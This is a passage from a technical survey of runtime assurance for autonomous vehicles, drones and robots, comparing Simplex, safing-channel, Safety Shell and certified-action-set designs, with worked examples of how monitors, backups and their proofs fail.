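The split is valid only if the planner cannot undermine the checker. A planner that can override a refusal by reporting that the alley is wide enough is itself safety-critical. One way to test a design is to suppose that an attacker controls the planner and knows every detail of the system. If the attacker could cause a crash, the planner needs a strict level too.

ISO 26262 also deals only with faults, such as broken hardware and software bugs. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, where the system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. For example, a checker developed flawlessly to ASIL D can still approve a path through a pedestrian it has not detected. Functional insufficiencies seem to be the larger problem. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), a survey that also proposes a new architecture,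 cites an analysis of cases in which test cars' automated driving disengaged. Faults accounted for 14 per cent of the cases and functional insufficiencies for 69 per cent.

### One rejected plan in four designs

Suppose a tree falls across the road 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and the planner keeps producing plans that maintain that speed. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would stop the car in 40 metres.

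With only a doer and a checker, the checker rejects the plan and shuts the driving function down, so the car receives no commands. If the car rolls on, slowing at 0.5 metres per second squared, it hits the tree at about 18 metres per second. Shutting down is safe for a machine that is harmless when idle, but a moving car has to keep steering and braking after a failure.

In a Simplex architecture, the decision logic switches to a backup controller, which brakes and stops the car 20 metres short of the tree. The decision logic does not check the backup's plan, so, as Koopman and colleagues point out, the backup itself must be highly reliable. This is feasible for a controller that only brakes, but harder for one that has to find a way to the side of the road.

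The patent gives the backup planner, called the safing planner, its own checker. If a checker rejects a plan, it sends nothing. A simple selector passes on the primary plan if it receives one, and otherwise the safing plan. If it receives neither, it cuts the throttle and applies the brakes. In the example, the selector might wait 0.2 seconds before treating the primary plan as missing. The car travels another 4 metres in that time and stops 16 metres short of the tree.

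The safing checker also stores the last plan that passed and retests it at every step, much like Black-Box Simplex. If the tree makes the safing planner fail too, the car can follow the stored plan as long as that plan still avoids the tree. Every safing plan must end with the car at rest, because a swerve around the tree at full speed might lead to a boulder beyond the range of the sensors.

The safing channel also limits how much the primary planner may accelerate or turn, so that the car can still carry out the safing plan. At 25 metres per second, for example, the car would need 62.5 metres to stop, and braking alone could no longer keep it safe.

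**Several complete driving systems and an arbiter.** Hanselaar and colleagues object that a simple fallback often ends the journey, and that stopping in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing is not safe. Their Safety Shell runs two or more different driving systems in parallel, each able to continue the journey. An arbiter follows three rules:

1. It uses the preferred system if safety and comfort allow.
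2. If that system's plan leads to danger, it switches to another system with a safe and sufficiently preferred plan.
3. If the danger is immediate and no system has a safe plan, it starts an emergency manoeuvre.

In the example, a second system might plan to slow down and pass the tree in a free lane. The arbiter does not have to switch at once, because the car could drive on for one second and still stop in time. It can use part of that second to check whether the first system corrects itself.

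The arbiter estimates a plan's risk by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding up the results. It accepts plans whose risk is below a threshold that the designers set by experiment, so it does not give the kind of guarantee that a Simplex safe set gives. In simulations by Hanselaar and colleagues, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted automated driving less often.

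### When the checker, the fallback or the arbiter fails

The table compares the three simpler designs.

| Failure | Doer and checker alone | Simplex | Two checked channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary checker stops working | Car loses its commands | Backup takes over if the logic is built to default to it | Safing plan takes over |
| Primary checker accepts a dangerous plan | Car follows it | Car follows it | Car follows it |
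| Fallback produces a dangerous plan | No fallback | Car follows it if the backup is in control | Its checker rejects it, and the car can use the stored plan |
| Selector stops working | No selector | Same as a failure of the checker | Emergency stop, if silence triggers one |

The checker needs the strictest development because of the case in the second row. The patented design protects against a checker that stops responding, but it relies on the checker never approving a dangerous plan.

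The patent's design also stops the car unnecessarily after some failures. The same two channels appear again in a later stage that turns the plan into speed and steering commands. If the primary checker in that stage crashes, the safing checker also stops producing output and the selector triggers an emergency stop, even though the safing channel was still working. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this stop is unnecessary.

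A selector that only checks which messages have arrived is easy to verify. The Safety Shell's arbiter also has to estimate risks, rank the driving systems and produce the emergency manoeuvre, so one fault in it could disable both the choice of system and the emergency manoeuvre. Even switching between redundant computers can be complicated. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes a Level 3 vehicle whose designers chose not to duplicate every part, so its arbitration logic had to manage many combinations of working and failed parts.

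Other designs try options in ranked order. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a simulated car plans to move into the left lane. After 1.9 seconds, the checker finds that the car's escape path could enter space another vehicle might occupy, and rejects the lane change. If no other behaviour passes, the car can follow a stored fail-safe path. The last option is an emergency stop, which the system does not check because it has no fallback.

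*Mosaic* (2026) applies a single checker to both a rule-based and a learned planner, and moves to the next-best plan when the checker rejects one. The checker looks two seconds ahead for collisions that would be the car's fault, assuming that other road users keep their present velocity. Two seconds is too short at high speeds. The two planners' original emergency brake slows the car at 4.05 metres per second squared, so stopping from 20 metres per second takes 49 metres, but the car covers only 40 metres in two seconds at that speed. With that brake, the check leaves enough room to stop for a stationary obstacle only below about 16 metres per second.

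### Simplex-Drive and learned lane changes

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) apply the ordinary Simplex design to a learned driving controller in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*. The primary controller in their system, Simplex-Drive, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A verified "mode management unit" monitors the car and switches between the network and a backup controller according to safety conditions.

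The backup uses velocity obstacles, which are the sets of velocities at which the car would hit another vehicle if that vehicle kept its present velocity. Suppose the car wants to move into a lane where another car is 20 metres behind and travelling 5 metres per second faster. If neither changed speed after the move, they would collide in four seconds, so the backup has to rule out changing lanes at the current speed. It could keep the car in its lane or speed it up by at least 5 metres per second. Other drivers do change speed, so the backup has to recalculate constantly and keep a safety margin.

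Chen and colleagues prove the design correct and test it on lane changes in dense simulated traffic. They report that it always kept the car safe without sacrificing performance, even when the network's commands would have led the car out of the safe states. *Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control* describes a similar design and proves that its decision module avoids collisions. On performance, the paper claims only that the car kept "a considerable level of efficiency" in highway simulations with different volumes of traffic.

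### When a safe command makes the trip impossible

A safe command can still prevent a car from reaching its destination. Suppose a delivery car has 11 kilometres left to drive and enough fuel for 12. If the planner's command takes the car past its exit and the detour adds 3 kilometres, the car will run out of fuel before it arrives, even though it never came near a collision.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds mission requirements to the monitor. A mission consists of checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and a fuel budget. The monitor predicts the effects of a command over several steps and accepts it only if, at every step, the car stays safe and can still complete the mission. Otherwise, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

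Faults were injected into the mission commands of a simulated car, for example to make it skip a checkpoint. Each method in the table was tested on the same 108 runs. The Simplex layer is adapted from Simplex-Drive.

| Safety layer | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Takeovers per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
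| Monitor of the present mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

Simplex could not detect these faults because nobody had given it the mission's requirements. Monitoring the present state detected many faults, but too late to save the missions. Extending the predictive monitor's look-ahead from one step to four raised the share of missions completed from 52 to 72 per cent and reduced takeovers from 16.8 to 5.2 per run.

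In a smaller test, a learned controller completed 28 per cent of 36 missions on its own, 25 per cent with the Simplex layer and 75 per cent with the mission-level monitor.

The fallback is the weak part. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs and found that the fallback had taken over in all of them, but the mission still failed. In 24 of them, the car also failed the ordinary driving-safety requirements. Unlike a verified Simplex backup, this fallback has not been proven safe.

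The framework also replaces commands that threaten the mission, just as it replaces those that threaten a collision. In dense traffic, a safe command that misses an exit may be better than an unproven fallback. Designers could let the monitor reject a command on mission grounds only if it has verified that the replacement is safe.

### What NVIDIA has disclosed about its two driving stacks

Carmakers now sell cars that combine learned planners with conventional safety software. NVIDIA calls the software it developed for the Mercedes-Benz CLA a "dual-stack architecture". An end-to-end AI model does the core driving by turning sensor data into driving decisions. A "parallel classical safety stack", built on NVIDIA's Halos safety system, adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety parameters.

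NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the work in Las Vegas in January 2026. According to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), he said that Alpamayo, the company's new driving model, is trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that the full stack also includes a "policy and safety evaluator". The name suggests a component that judges plans or chooses between the stacks, but these accounts do not explain how it works. They leave several questions open:

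- Does the classical stack check every plan, or act only when a collision is close?
- Does it replace the whole plan or adjust it?
- Does it use its own sensors and its own model of the road?
- What happens if the evaluator fails?
- How often does the classical stack intervene?

Without these answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the design is closer to Simplex, to two checked channels or to ordinary automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA cites the CLA's five-star Euro NCAP rating. The car's active safety features contributed to that rating, but it does not show how well the two stacks work together.

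The software is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times and is the final fallback. A design that hands control back abruptly may be acceptable at that level but would not be enough for a car without a driver.

### Can a checker avoid the perception problem?

The main objection to doer-checker designs is that the checker, like the doer, needs accurate information about what is on the road. Detecting an obstacle is harder than calculating a stopping distance. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road, after its software had failed to identify her reliably and so mispredicted her path. A checker that relied on the same identification could also have mispredicted it. Koopman and colleagues assume that the model of the road contains all the obstacles.

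Researchers have several replies, which make the problem smaller without removing it. One is to give the checker an easier question. To avoid a collision, it needs to know only that something is in the way, not whether it is a pedestrian or a bin. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, developed this approach, which later work calls Perception Simplex. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, its checker uses a conventional algorithm on data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at a distance x if

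y ≥ k·x + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This also gives a safe speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The checker is then certain to detect an obstacle 60 centimetres high from 40 metres away, so a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can drive at up to 20 metres per second, ignoring delays. For an obstacle 40 centimetres high, the guaranteed range is only 20 metres and the speed limit about 14 metres per second. The guarantee doesn't cover lower obstacles at these speeds, and the only response is a full stop.

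*Synergistic Simplex* describes a less drastic response. Before overriding the planner, the checker tells it which constraint it violated and asks for a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the safety layer takes over. The proof shows that the chosen action is always safe if the checker never accepts an unsafe one. But it does not account for the time the planner needs to recalculate, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres every tenth of a second.

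The design also lets the safety layer use a neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries, although safety standards normally prohibit this. Part of the justification is that lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's results. However, they may use the same sensors, so a dirty lens could affect both.

Another approach is to require the main controller to supply evidence for its plan. In *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues), a monitor checks this evidence, which the controller cannot forge, and does no perception of its own. For example, the controller might have to support a claim that the lane is clear with authenticated lidar readings that cover the whole lane. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the project, compares this to a problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. The approach works only for claims that designers can reduce to a simple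 test, which is much harder to do for a claim that a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

Designers can also check each plan against several independently developed models of the road, as in the Safety Shell. If each of three models missed 1 per cent of obstacles independently, all three would miss only one obstacle in a million, though heavy rain could make them fail together. Using more models also produces more false alarms. If each model reported a non-existent obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, the car would have to deal with about three such reports over that distance. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that when two models disagree, the car can't determine which one is wrong.

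One alternative is to limit the planner to space that is free in both its own model and the safety model. The planner then steers around false obstacles instead of triggering the fallback, but it drives more cautiously.

Sensors outside the car can detect what its own sensors miss. In *CoSafe* (2026), a roadside unit sends a safe trajectory to a car whose plan it classifies as unsafe, and a switch in the car selects that trajectory instead of the car's own. If no message arrives, the car continues with its original plan, so losing the radio link removes the protection without stopping the car. In Koopman's design, by contrast, the plan is blocked if the checker sends no signal.

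## How do runtime assurance systems themselves fail?

A runtime assurance system with a sound design can still fail, because its safety proof assumes that data are fresh, programs run on time and the backup controller is ready. The clearest documented case is the simulated drone that crashed 34 times after its monitor had correctly switched to the backup. Desai and colleagues had a tool that tests a program under many orders of execution. It can find errors in the logic, but it tries only orders that fit the assumed timing, so it can't find a delay that the timing model rules out.

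### Old data and widely spaced checks

Suppose an aircraft has to stay at least 30 metres from the one it is following. The lead aircraft's position reports stop arriving, so the follower's monitor estimates the lead's position as if it were still flying straight. If the lead has begun a level 3 g turn, the estimate is wrong by 14 metres after one second and by 31 metres, more than the required separation, after 1.5 seconds.

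Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking for missing "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a component is still running, and for values outside a reasonable range. A frozen sensor can pass both checks by repeating a plausible value, so each measurement also needs a timestamp. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* adds that the lead aircraft must sample all the values in a position report at the same moment. Otherwise the report could combine a new position with an old speed and describe a state the aircraft was never in.

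Even with perfect data, the machine can cross the switching boundary between two checks. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, work out how much room this takes for a fixed-wing drone in a circular airspace. An unverified controller flies in an inner circle. In the ring around it, a backup turns the drone towards the centre and flies it back in a straight line. The ring must be at least

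V·τ + 2R

wide, where V is the drone's top speed, τ the time between checks and R its largest turning radius. At 28 metres per second and a turn rate of 0.2 radians per second, R is 140 metres. Checking every half second adds 14 metres to the 280 metres needed for the turn, while checking every five seconds adds 140.

### A backup that starts badly or not at all

Many controllers add up past errors to correct for steady disturbances, such as a heavy load. This can cause trouble if the backup runs in the background while the primary controller is in control. Suppose a drone's backup is set to hold a height of 10 metres, but the primary flies at 8 metres for ten seconds. The backup's accumulated error reaches 20 metre-seconds. If the backup adds 0.1 metres per second squared of upward acceleration for each metre-second, it takes over with an unwanted upward acceleration of 2 metres per second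 squared.

A common remedy is to set the total at the handover so that the backup's first command matches the last one sent. This also prevents a jolt, but it can be dangerous in an emergency. In the wall example, the monitor switches after 1.3 seconds, when the vehicle must brake fully at once. If the backup instead took half a second to move smoothly from full acceleration to full braking, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 1.1 metres per second. Designers who want a smooth handover therefore have to switch earlier.

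Damage to the machine may also leave the backup unable to keep it safe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address this in RSimplex by adding a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model. RSimplex can switch to a backup designed to tolerate certain physical faults when this estimate grows too large or when the machine nears the edge of its safe region.

If the backup is a person, the emergency itself may disable them. The hazard analysis lists distraction, disorientation and blackouts under high g among the ways a safety pilot could be compromised. A neural network that commands an extreme turn could therefore incapacitate the pilot who needs to override it.

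### Several protections acting at once

Have Leash, the planned formation flight in the hazard analysis, has three layers of protection: a filter against collisions and geofence violations, an envelope monitor for quantities such as angle of attack, and a safety pilot. The layers are not synchronized, so more than one could act at once.

The filter's command reaches the aircraft unless the pilot takes over or the envelope monitor detects a violation and gives the pilot control. This fixed order of authority does not stop the layers from interfering with one another. The envelope monitor may limit how fast the control surfaces move, so an abrupt correction by the filter could trigger it and end the test. The analysis does not establish how much margin the filter needs to avoid this.

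Changing a setting in flight can also invalidate the safety proof, which requires the aircraft to start inside its safe set. If an engineer enters a new geofence just ahead of the aircraft, the filter may be unable to keep the aircraft inside it. The analysis therefore requires the interface to check that the aircraft is far enough from a new fence before passing the fence to the filter. The analysis also assumes that the pilot is flying when the fence changes.

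### One fault that disables both controllers

Failures with a shared cause make a backup less effective, just as they do majority voting. If the primary and backup controllers each fail in one mission out of a thousand, and 1 per cent of those failures have a shared cause, both will fail in the same mission about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The primary and backup controllers can fail together if they share a computer. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018), in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, point out that several early Simplex designs ran both controllers and the monitor on one processor and operating system. Those designs protected against bad logic in the primary controller, but an operating system crash could stop the backup too. Putting the controllers on separate cores of one chip may not be enough,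 because a fault in a core with full privileges could change the power or clock settings of the whole chip.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design for deep-learning controllers that uses a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts. The hypervisor reserves cache and memory bandwidth so that one part cannot slow another down. The design ran on a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm and on a small rover. The parts still share the hypervisor, so it has to be trustworthy.

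Running the two controllers on separate computers does not help if both rely on the same wrong information. The hazard analysis lists loss of GPS as a possible cause of both collisions and airspace violations. Learned models can create a similar dependence. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of shared failures in systems that use the same representations and data both to choose actions and to judge them. A car has the same weakness if its checker relies on its planner's perception.

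### System-Level Simplex

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the trusted parts onto dedicated hardware. The complex controller can still run on an ordinary processor and operating system, and the machine stays protected if either fails. Their design process automatically builds and checks a description of the architecture, then generates code for the hardware.

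The design withstood faults injected into the controller and the operating system in tests on an inverted pendulum. The same work also applied the design to a cardiac pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of pacemaker. The pendulum tests show that the separation works for the injected faults, but they do not provide a failure rate in the field.

In a related industrial case study, Bak used model checking, which explores every state a model can reach, to help create and verify the decision logic. He then generated the hardware code from that logic, which removes one chance for a programmer to make a mistake.

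### Restarting the computer while the machine is moving

Extra hardware costs money, so Jagtap and colleagues use a single processor and restart it when the software fails. A watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it, makes this possible. In each control cycle:

1. The primary controller computes a command. The monitor checks it and stores its decision with the number of the current cycle.
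2. Just before the cycle ends, the backup computes its own command from new sensor readings.
3. A small trusted program reads the stored cycle number. If it is correct, the program sends the chosen command and resets the watchdog.
4. If the number is out of date, the monitor or the backup has missed its deadline. The program leaves the watchdog alone, and the computer restarts with a fresh copy of its software from read-only storage.

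The actuators hold their last command during a restart. The monitor therefore accepts a command only if the machine would stay safe throughout and be recoverable afterward, both for one normal cycle and for a cycle followed by a restart. Electrical signals can also become invalid during a restart, so Jagtap and colleagues suggest using a separate chip to keep the actuator command steady.

This protection reduces performance. Suppose a control cycle in the wall example takes 0.1 seconds and a restart takes 0.5 seconds. If the computer failed just after commanding full acceleration, the vehicle would accelerate for another 0.6 seconds. The monitor must therefore reject full acceleration from 0.8 seconds onwards, instead of from 1.3 seconds.

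A slow restart may leave an unstable machine with no safe region. For example, if a pendulum has its weight half a metre above the pivot and receives no new corrections, a small error in its tilt grows almost fivefold in half a second and about 3,500-fold in two seconds. System-Level Simplex avoids this problem because its backup keeps running while the other computer restarts.

Jagtap and colleagues tested their design by injecting faults into the software controlling an inverted pendulum and a helicopter with three degrees of freedom. Their guarantee assumes that the hardware is reliable and that faults can stop the trusted programs but not change what they do. It also assumes that the computer works long enough after each restart for the backup to act. That assumption would fail if a particular sensor reading triggered a bug on every restart.

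| Fault | Simplex on one computer | System-Level Simplex | Restart-based design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad logic in the primary | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Operating system crash | Not protected | Protected | Protected if the restart is fast enough |
| Fault in the primary's processor | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Wrong data from a shared sensor | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

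### What a machine-checked proof covers

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second monitor watching the first would itself need checking, so engineers try to verify the safety layer before use, often in pieces. For example, they might prove that the monitor works if position data are accurate to 10 centimetres, and separately show that the sensors achieve this accuracy.

Slagel and colleagues, who work at NASA's Langley Research Center, used PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They modelled Simplex as a hybrid program, which combines software decisions with continuous motion. They then proved a general rule that a system is always safe if engineers can establish three facts:

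- The system starts in a safe state that either the monitor accepts or the backup can handle.
- While the primary is in control, the system stays safe between checks, and it is always in a state that the monitor accepts or the backup can handle.
- From any state the backup can handle, the system stays safe for as long as the backup runs.

A second rule covers designs that return control to the primary controller. A third shows that at least one possible run gets the system back to a state the monitor accepts, but not that every run will.

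Slagel and colleagues applied the rules to the circular airspace, to a drone following another, and to a drone that moves sideways to avoid oncoming traffic. In all three examples, the primary controller is a black box, but the proofs assume limits on its speed that something else has to enforce. The examples also leave out wind and sensor errors.

The condition published for the following drone appears to be wrong. Suppose both drones fly at between 10 and 20 metres per second, the follower can slow down at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every half second. In the worst case the gap shrinks by 5 metres before the next check and by another 10 metres during braking. The monitor must therefore switch while the gap is still at least 15 metres more than the required minimum, D. The published condition for leaving the primary in control is

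gap > D + (Vmax − Vmin)·t − A·t²/2, with t = τ + (Vmax − Vmin)/A,

where A is the braking rate. This gives a margin of only 9.4 metres, so the follower could end up 5.6 metres too close. The formula treats the delay as braking time, and the margin therefore shrinks as checks become less frequent.

The mistake may exist only in print, because the machine-checked proof is in a separate public library. But Slagel and colleagues also report that the proof revealed a limit on the time between checks, τ ≤ (Vmax − Vmin)/A, and the printed margin falls to zero exactly at that limit. Engineers should check the library version before relying on either formula.

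Generating the monitor directly from the verified model avoids copying errors of this kind. Desai and colleagues cite ModelPlex, which produces monitors that check whether the real machine behaves as the model predicts. These monitors can also detect the effects of wind or damage that the proof left out, but the system still needs a safe response when they detect a mismatch.

### Looking for requirements nobody wrote down

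A proof can show that a system meets its requirements, but not that the list of requirements is complete. The Have Leash analysis uses systems theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for missing requirements. Analysts draw every command and piece of feedback in the system, then ask how each could cause harm. These examples apply STPA to the filter's collision avoidance.

| Way a command can be unsafe | Example |
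|---|---|
| Sent when it should not be | The filter turns away from a harmless aircraft and towards the geofence |
| Not sent when needed | The filter passes on a command that leads to a collision |
| Too early or too late | The correction begins after the collision has become inevitable |
| Too long or too short | The filter returns control while the aircraft are still closing |

The analysis started from five kinds of accident, six hazards and 14 scenarios that could cause them. It led the team to add several signals to the design, including status reports from the neural network and records for later study. It also led to the check on new geofences.

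One of the resulting requirements is that if the filter fails to correct a command because of an error, it must send an error signal, and the aircraft then switches to the pilot. This requirement is weaker than it looks because a frozen filter may be unable to send the signal. Treating a missing heartbeat signal as a fault would cover that case, but a filter that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer would need an independent check.

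### Missed detections and false alarms

A monitor can fail to detect real danger (a missed detection) or intervene unnecessarily (a false alarm). With a given sensor, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose a monitor in the wall example measures how much room the vehicle would have left after stopping. The measurement has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the monitor intervenes if the result is below a chosen threshold. The table gives the chance that a single reading leads to a wrong decision.

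| Threshold | Missed detection when no room is left | False alarm when 40 cm is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 16% | 0.13% |
| 20 cm | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 30 cm | 0.13% | 16% |

If the sensor errors are independent and the monitor checks ten times per second, even the 10-centimetre threshold causes a false alarm about every 74 seconds while the vehicle has 40 centimetres to spare. If the sensor's error were halved, a 20-centimetre threshold would reduce each kind of monitor error to about one reading in 30,000.

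The right balance between missed and needless interventions depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a fighter's ground collision system, where needless interventions disrupt the mission, with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening for no reason. The Have Leash analysis requires designers to set acceptable rates for both errors but gives no figures.

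False alarms can also lead people to turn the protection off, as the designers of Auto GCAS recognised. Hobbs and colleagues explain that people tend to expect machines to be perfect at first and lose trust quickly after an error. Suppose one system detects 99.9 per cent of dangers, but pilots leave it on for only 70 per cent of their flying time because of its false alarms. Another detects 95 per cent and stays on for 99 per cent of the time. If danger is equally likely at any time, the first system detects about 70 per cent of all dangers and the second about 94 per cent.

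## What does runtime assurance guarantee, and what does it leave unprotected?

Runtime assurance guarantees that a machine will meet its written safety requirement, whatever the primary controller commands, as long as seven premises hold. It does not guarantee that the requirement covers every kind of harm, or that the machine will finish its task. These limits apply even if every component works as designed.

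### Seven premises

The table shows how the wall example can go wrong when one premise is false and the rest hold. Unless the table gives other values, the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance.

| Premise | How it might be false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct start | The monitor is first switched on at 2.2 m/s | Hits the wall at 0.92 m/s |
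| Adequate model | The brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of 1 | Hits the wall at 0.63 m/s |
| Known state | The wall is 10 cm closer than the sensor reports | Hits the wall at 0.45 m/s |
| Bounded disturbance | The monitor allows for a push of 0.1 m/s² and accepts 1.9 m/s, but the push is 0.3 | Hits the wall at 0.89 m/s |
| Sound backup | The backup releases the brake at 0.5 m/s to avoid a jolt | Hits the wall at 0.5 m/s |
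| No path around the monitor | The primary controller can also command the motor directly | The monitor cannot limit the impact speed |
| A requirement that captures the harm | A person is standing 1 metre in front of the wall | Hits the person at 1.41 m/s, with the requirement still satisfied |

Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real machine deviates from it significantly, unless the model allows for the deviation.

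### Can the primary controller be replaced freely?

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the safety argument. It shows that the argument can fail if a monitor tests each proposed action statistically, for example with a learned critic or random simulations, and the primary controller can propose another after a rejection.

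Suppose every action the planner proposes is bad, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad action passes in k tries is

1 − 0.95^k,

which is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. The planner does not have to be malicious, since many modern planners generate a batch of candidates and use one that passes.

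How much retrying raises the risk depends on how the errors are related. If the same measurement error affects every test, the risk stays at 5 per cent. If no two errors occur together, the risk reaches 50 per cent after 10 tries and 100 per cent after 20. Engineers therefore need more than the error rate for a single proposal to calculate the risk from a planner that may retry.

A classic Simplex monitor avoids this problem because it applies a fixed test to a known state. A bad command fails that test no matter how often the planner issues it.

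### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by having the monitor compute a set of acceptable actions without relying on any information the planner provides about them. They call an action viable if it preserves the safety requirement and leaves the backup able to take over. Engineers must then limit the probability, r, that the set contains at least one nonviable action.

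The planner can now retry any number of times, and the risk in that cycle is still at most r, because a bad action can reach the actuators only if it is in the set. No weaker condition would protect against every planner, because a hostile planner that knew the true state could choose a bad action whenever the set contained one.

Suppose the vehicle in the wall example is moving at 1.3 metres per second, and its sensor shows that it is between 0.95 and 1.05 metres from the wall. The monitor calculates which commands, held for a tenth of a second, would leave the vehicle able to stop in time from every distance in that range. It accepts any acceleration up to −0.19 metres per second squared, so the vehicle must brake at least gently. It rejects any higher value, no matter how many times the controller retries. If the sensor showed that the distance was exactly 1 metre, the limit would be +0.18,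 and the vehicle could speed up slightly.

A rule that lets the planner skip the check when it reports high confidence would let it bypass the monitor, just as the car planner can override its checker. Letting the planner remove actions from the certified set, however, is harmless.

### How small risks add up

For a mission of T cycles, Wan and colleagues prove that

P(violation) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + η,

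where r₁ is the risk that the first cycle's certified set contains a bad action, and so on. The design risk, η, is the probability that the safety case prepared before operation does not hold, for instance because the backup fails to recover.

If the safety case holds and no certified set contains a bad action, then in every cycle the machine either carries out a viable action or switches to the backup from a state the backup can handle, so it stays safe. A violation therefore requires the safety case to fail or at least one certified set to contain a bad action, and its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these events. The primary controller does not appear in this bound, so engineers could replace it even in the middle of a mission.

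However, the summed risk grows with the length of the mission. A risk of one in a million per cycle can total 10 per cent over 100,000 cycles, which a monitor running ten times per second completes in less than three hours. To keep the total within one in a billion per hour, the risk per cycle would have to be about one in 36 trillion.

Wan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible states in each cycle so that, with probability 1 − Γ, the true state stays within its range in every cycle of the mission. The monitor uses a fixed calculation to accept only actions that are viable for every state in the current range. The risk of a violation is then at most Γ + η, regardless of the number of cycles.

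These ranges have to hold for all the state variables at the same time. If engineers combine 95 per cent ranges for 13 variables with independent errors, all 13 true values will lie inside their ranges only 51 per cent of the time.

The value of Γ must also hold for every primary controller, which may be difficult to ensure if perception is learned. Engineers might measure a position estimator's errors while one planner is driving, but a new planner may take the machine to places where the estimator is less accurate. Wan and colleagues warn that error ranges calibrated on one controller's runs do not automatically apply to another's. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses calibrated ranges for a system that guides aircraft along taxiways, and allows an action only if it is allowed for every state in the range. Anyone replacing that system's controller would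 have to check that the calibration still applied.

Under the theorem, designers can therefore replace the primary controller with any other, provided the state estimate is equally trustworthy under the new one. Wan and colleagues also leave designers to calculate η and the viable actions, and assume a single monitor between the planner and the actuators. A robot with separate monitors for several modules would need further analysis.

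### When two states look alike

Suppose a robot is about to tilt an opaque bottle over a plate. Tilting is harmless if the bottle is empty, but if it is full of rice, the rice will spill. Let r be the risk that the monitor permits the tilt when the bottle is full, and let its usefulness be the probability that it permits the tilt when the bottle is empty. Wan and colleagues' second theorem implies that

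usefulness ≤ r + δ,

where δ measures how well the monitor's observations distinguish the two cases. It is the largest difference that any event based on those observations can have in probability between a full and an empty bottle. It is 0 if the observations are the same in both cases and 1 if they always tell them apart.

The proof treats "the monitor permits the tilt" as an event based on the observations. This event has probability at most r when the bottle is full, and its probability can be at most δ higher when the bottle is empty.

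If δ is 0.1 and r is 0.01, usefulness is at most 0.11, so the monitor must refuse at least 89 per cent of harmless tilts. This limit holds for any algorithm, though better observations can raise it.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) ran this experiment with a robot arm. They compared a learned monitor that used only a camera with one that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, and calibrated both to let through about 12 per cent of spills. The table gives the results of 50 runs for each combination.

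| Sensors | Pours permitted, full bottle | Pours permitted, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The camera could not show whether the bottle was full, so the camera-only monitor treated both bottles almost alike. Adding touch sensing made the system much more useful without allowing more spills.

Missing information can also make the backup worse. In Kim and colleagues' other test, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With an infrared camera as well as an ordinary one, it succeeded in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 85 per cent of trials, because its learned backup had not learned that lifting the pan would help. After the system was trained to predict infrared images, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the ordinary camera, but it still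 estimated the temperature poorly and so intervened at less consistent temperatures.

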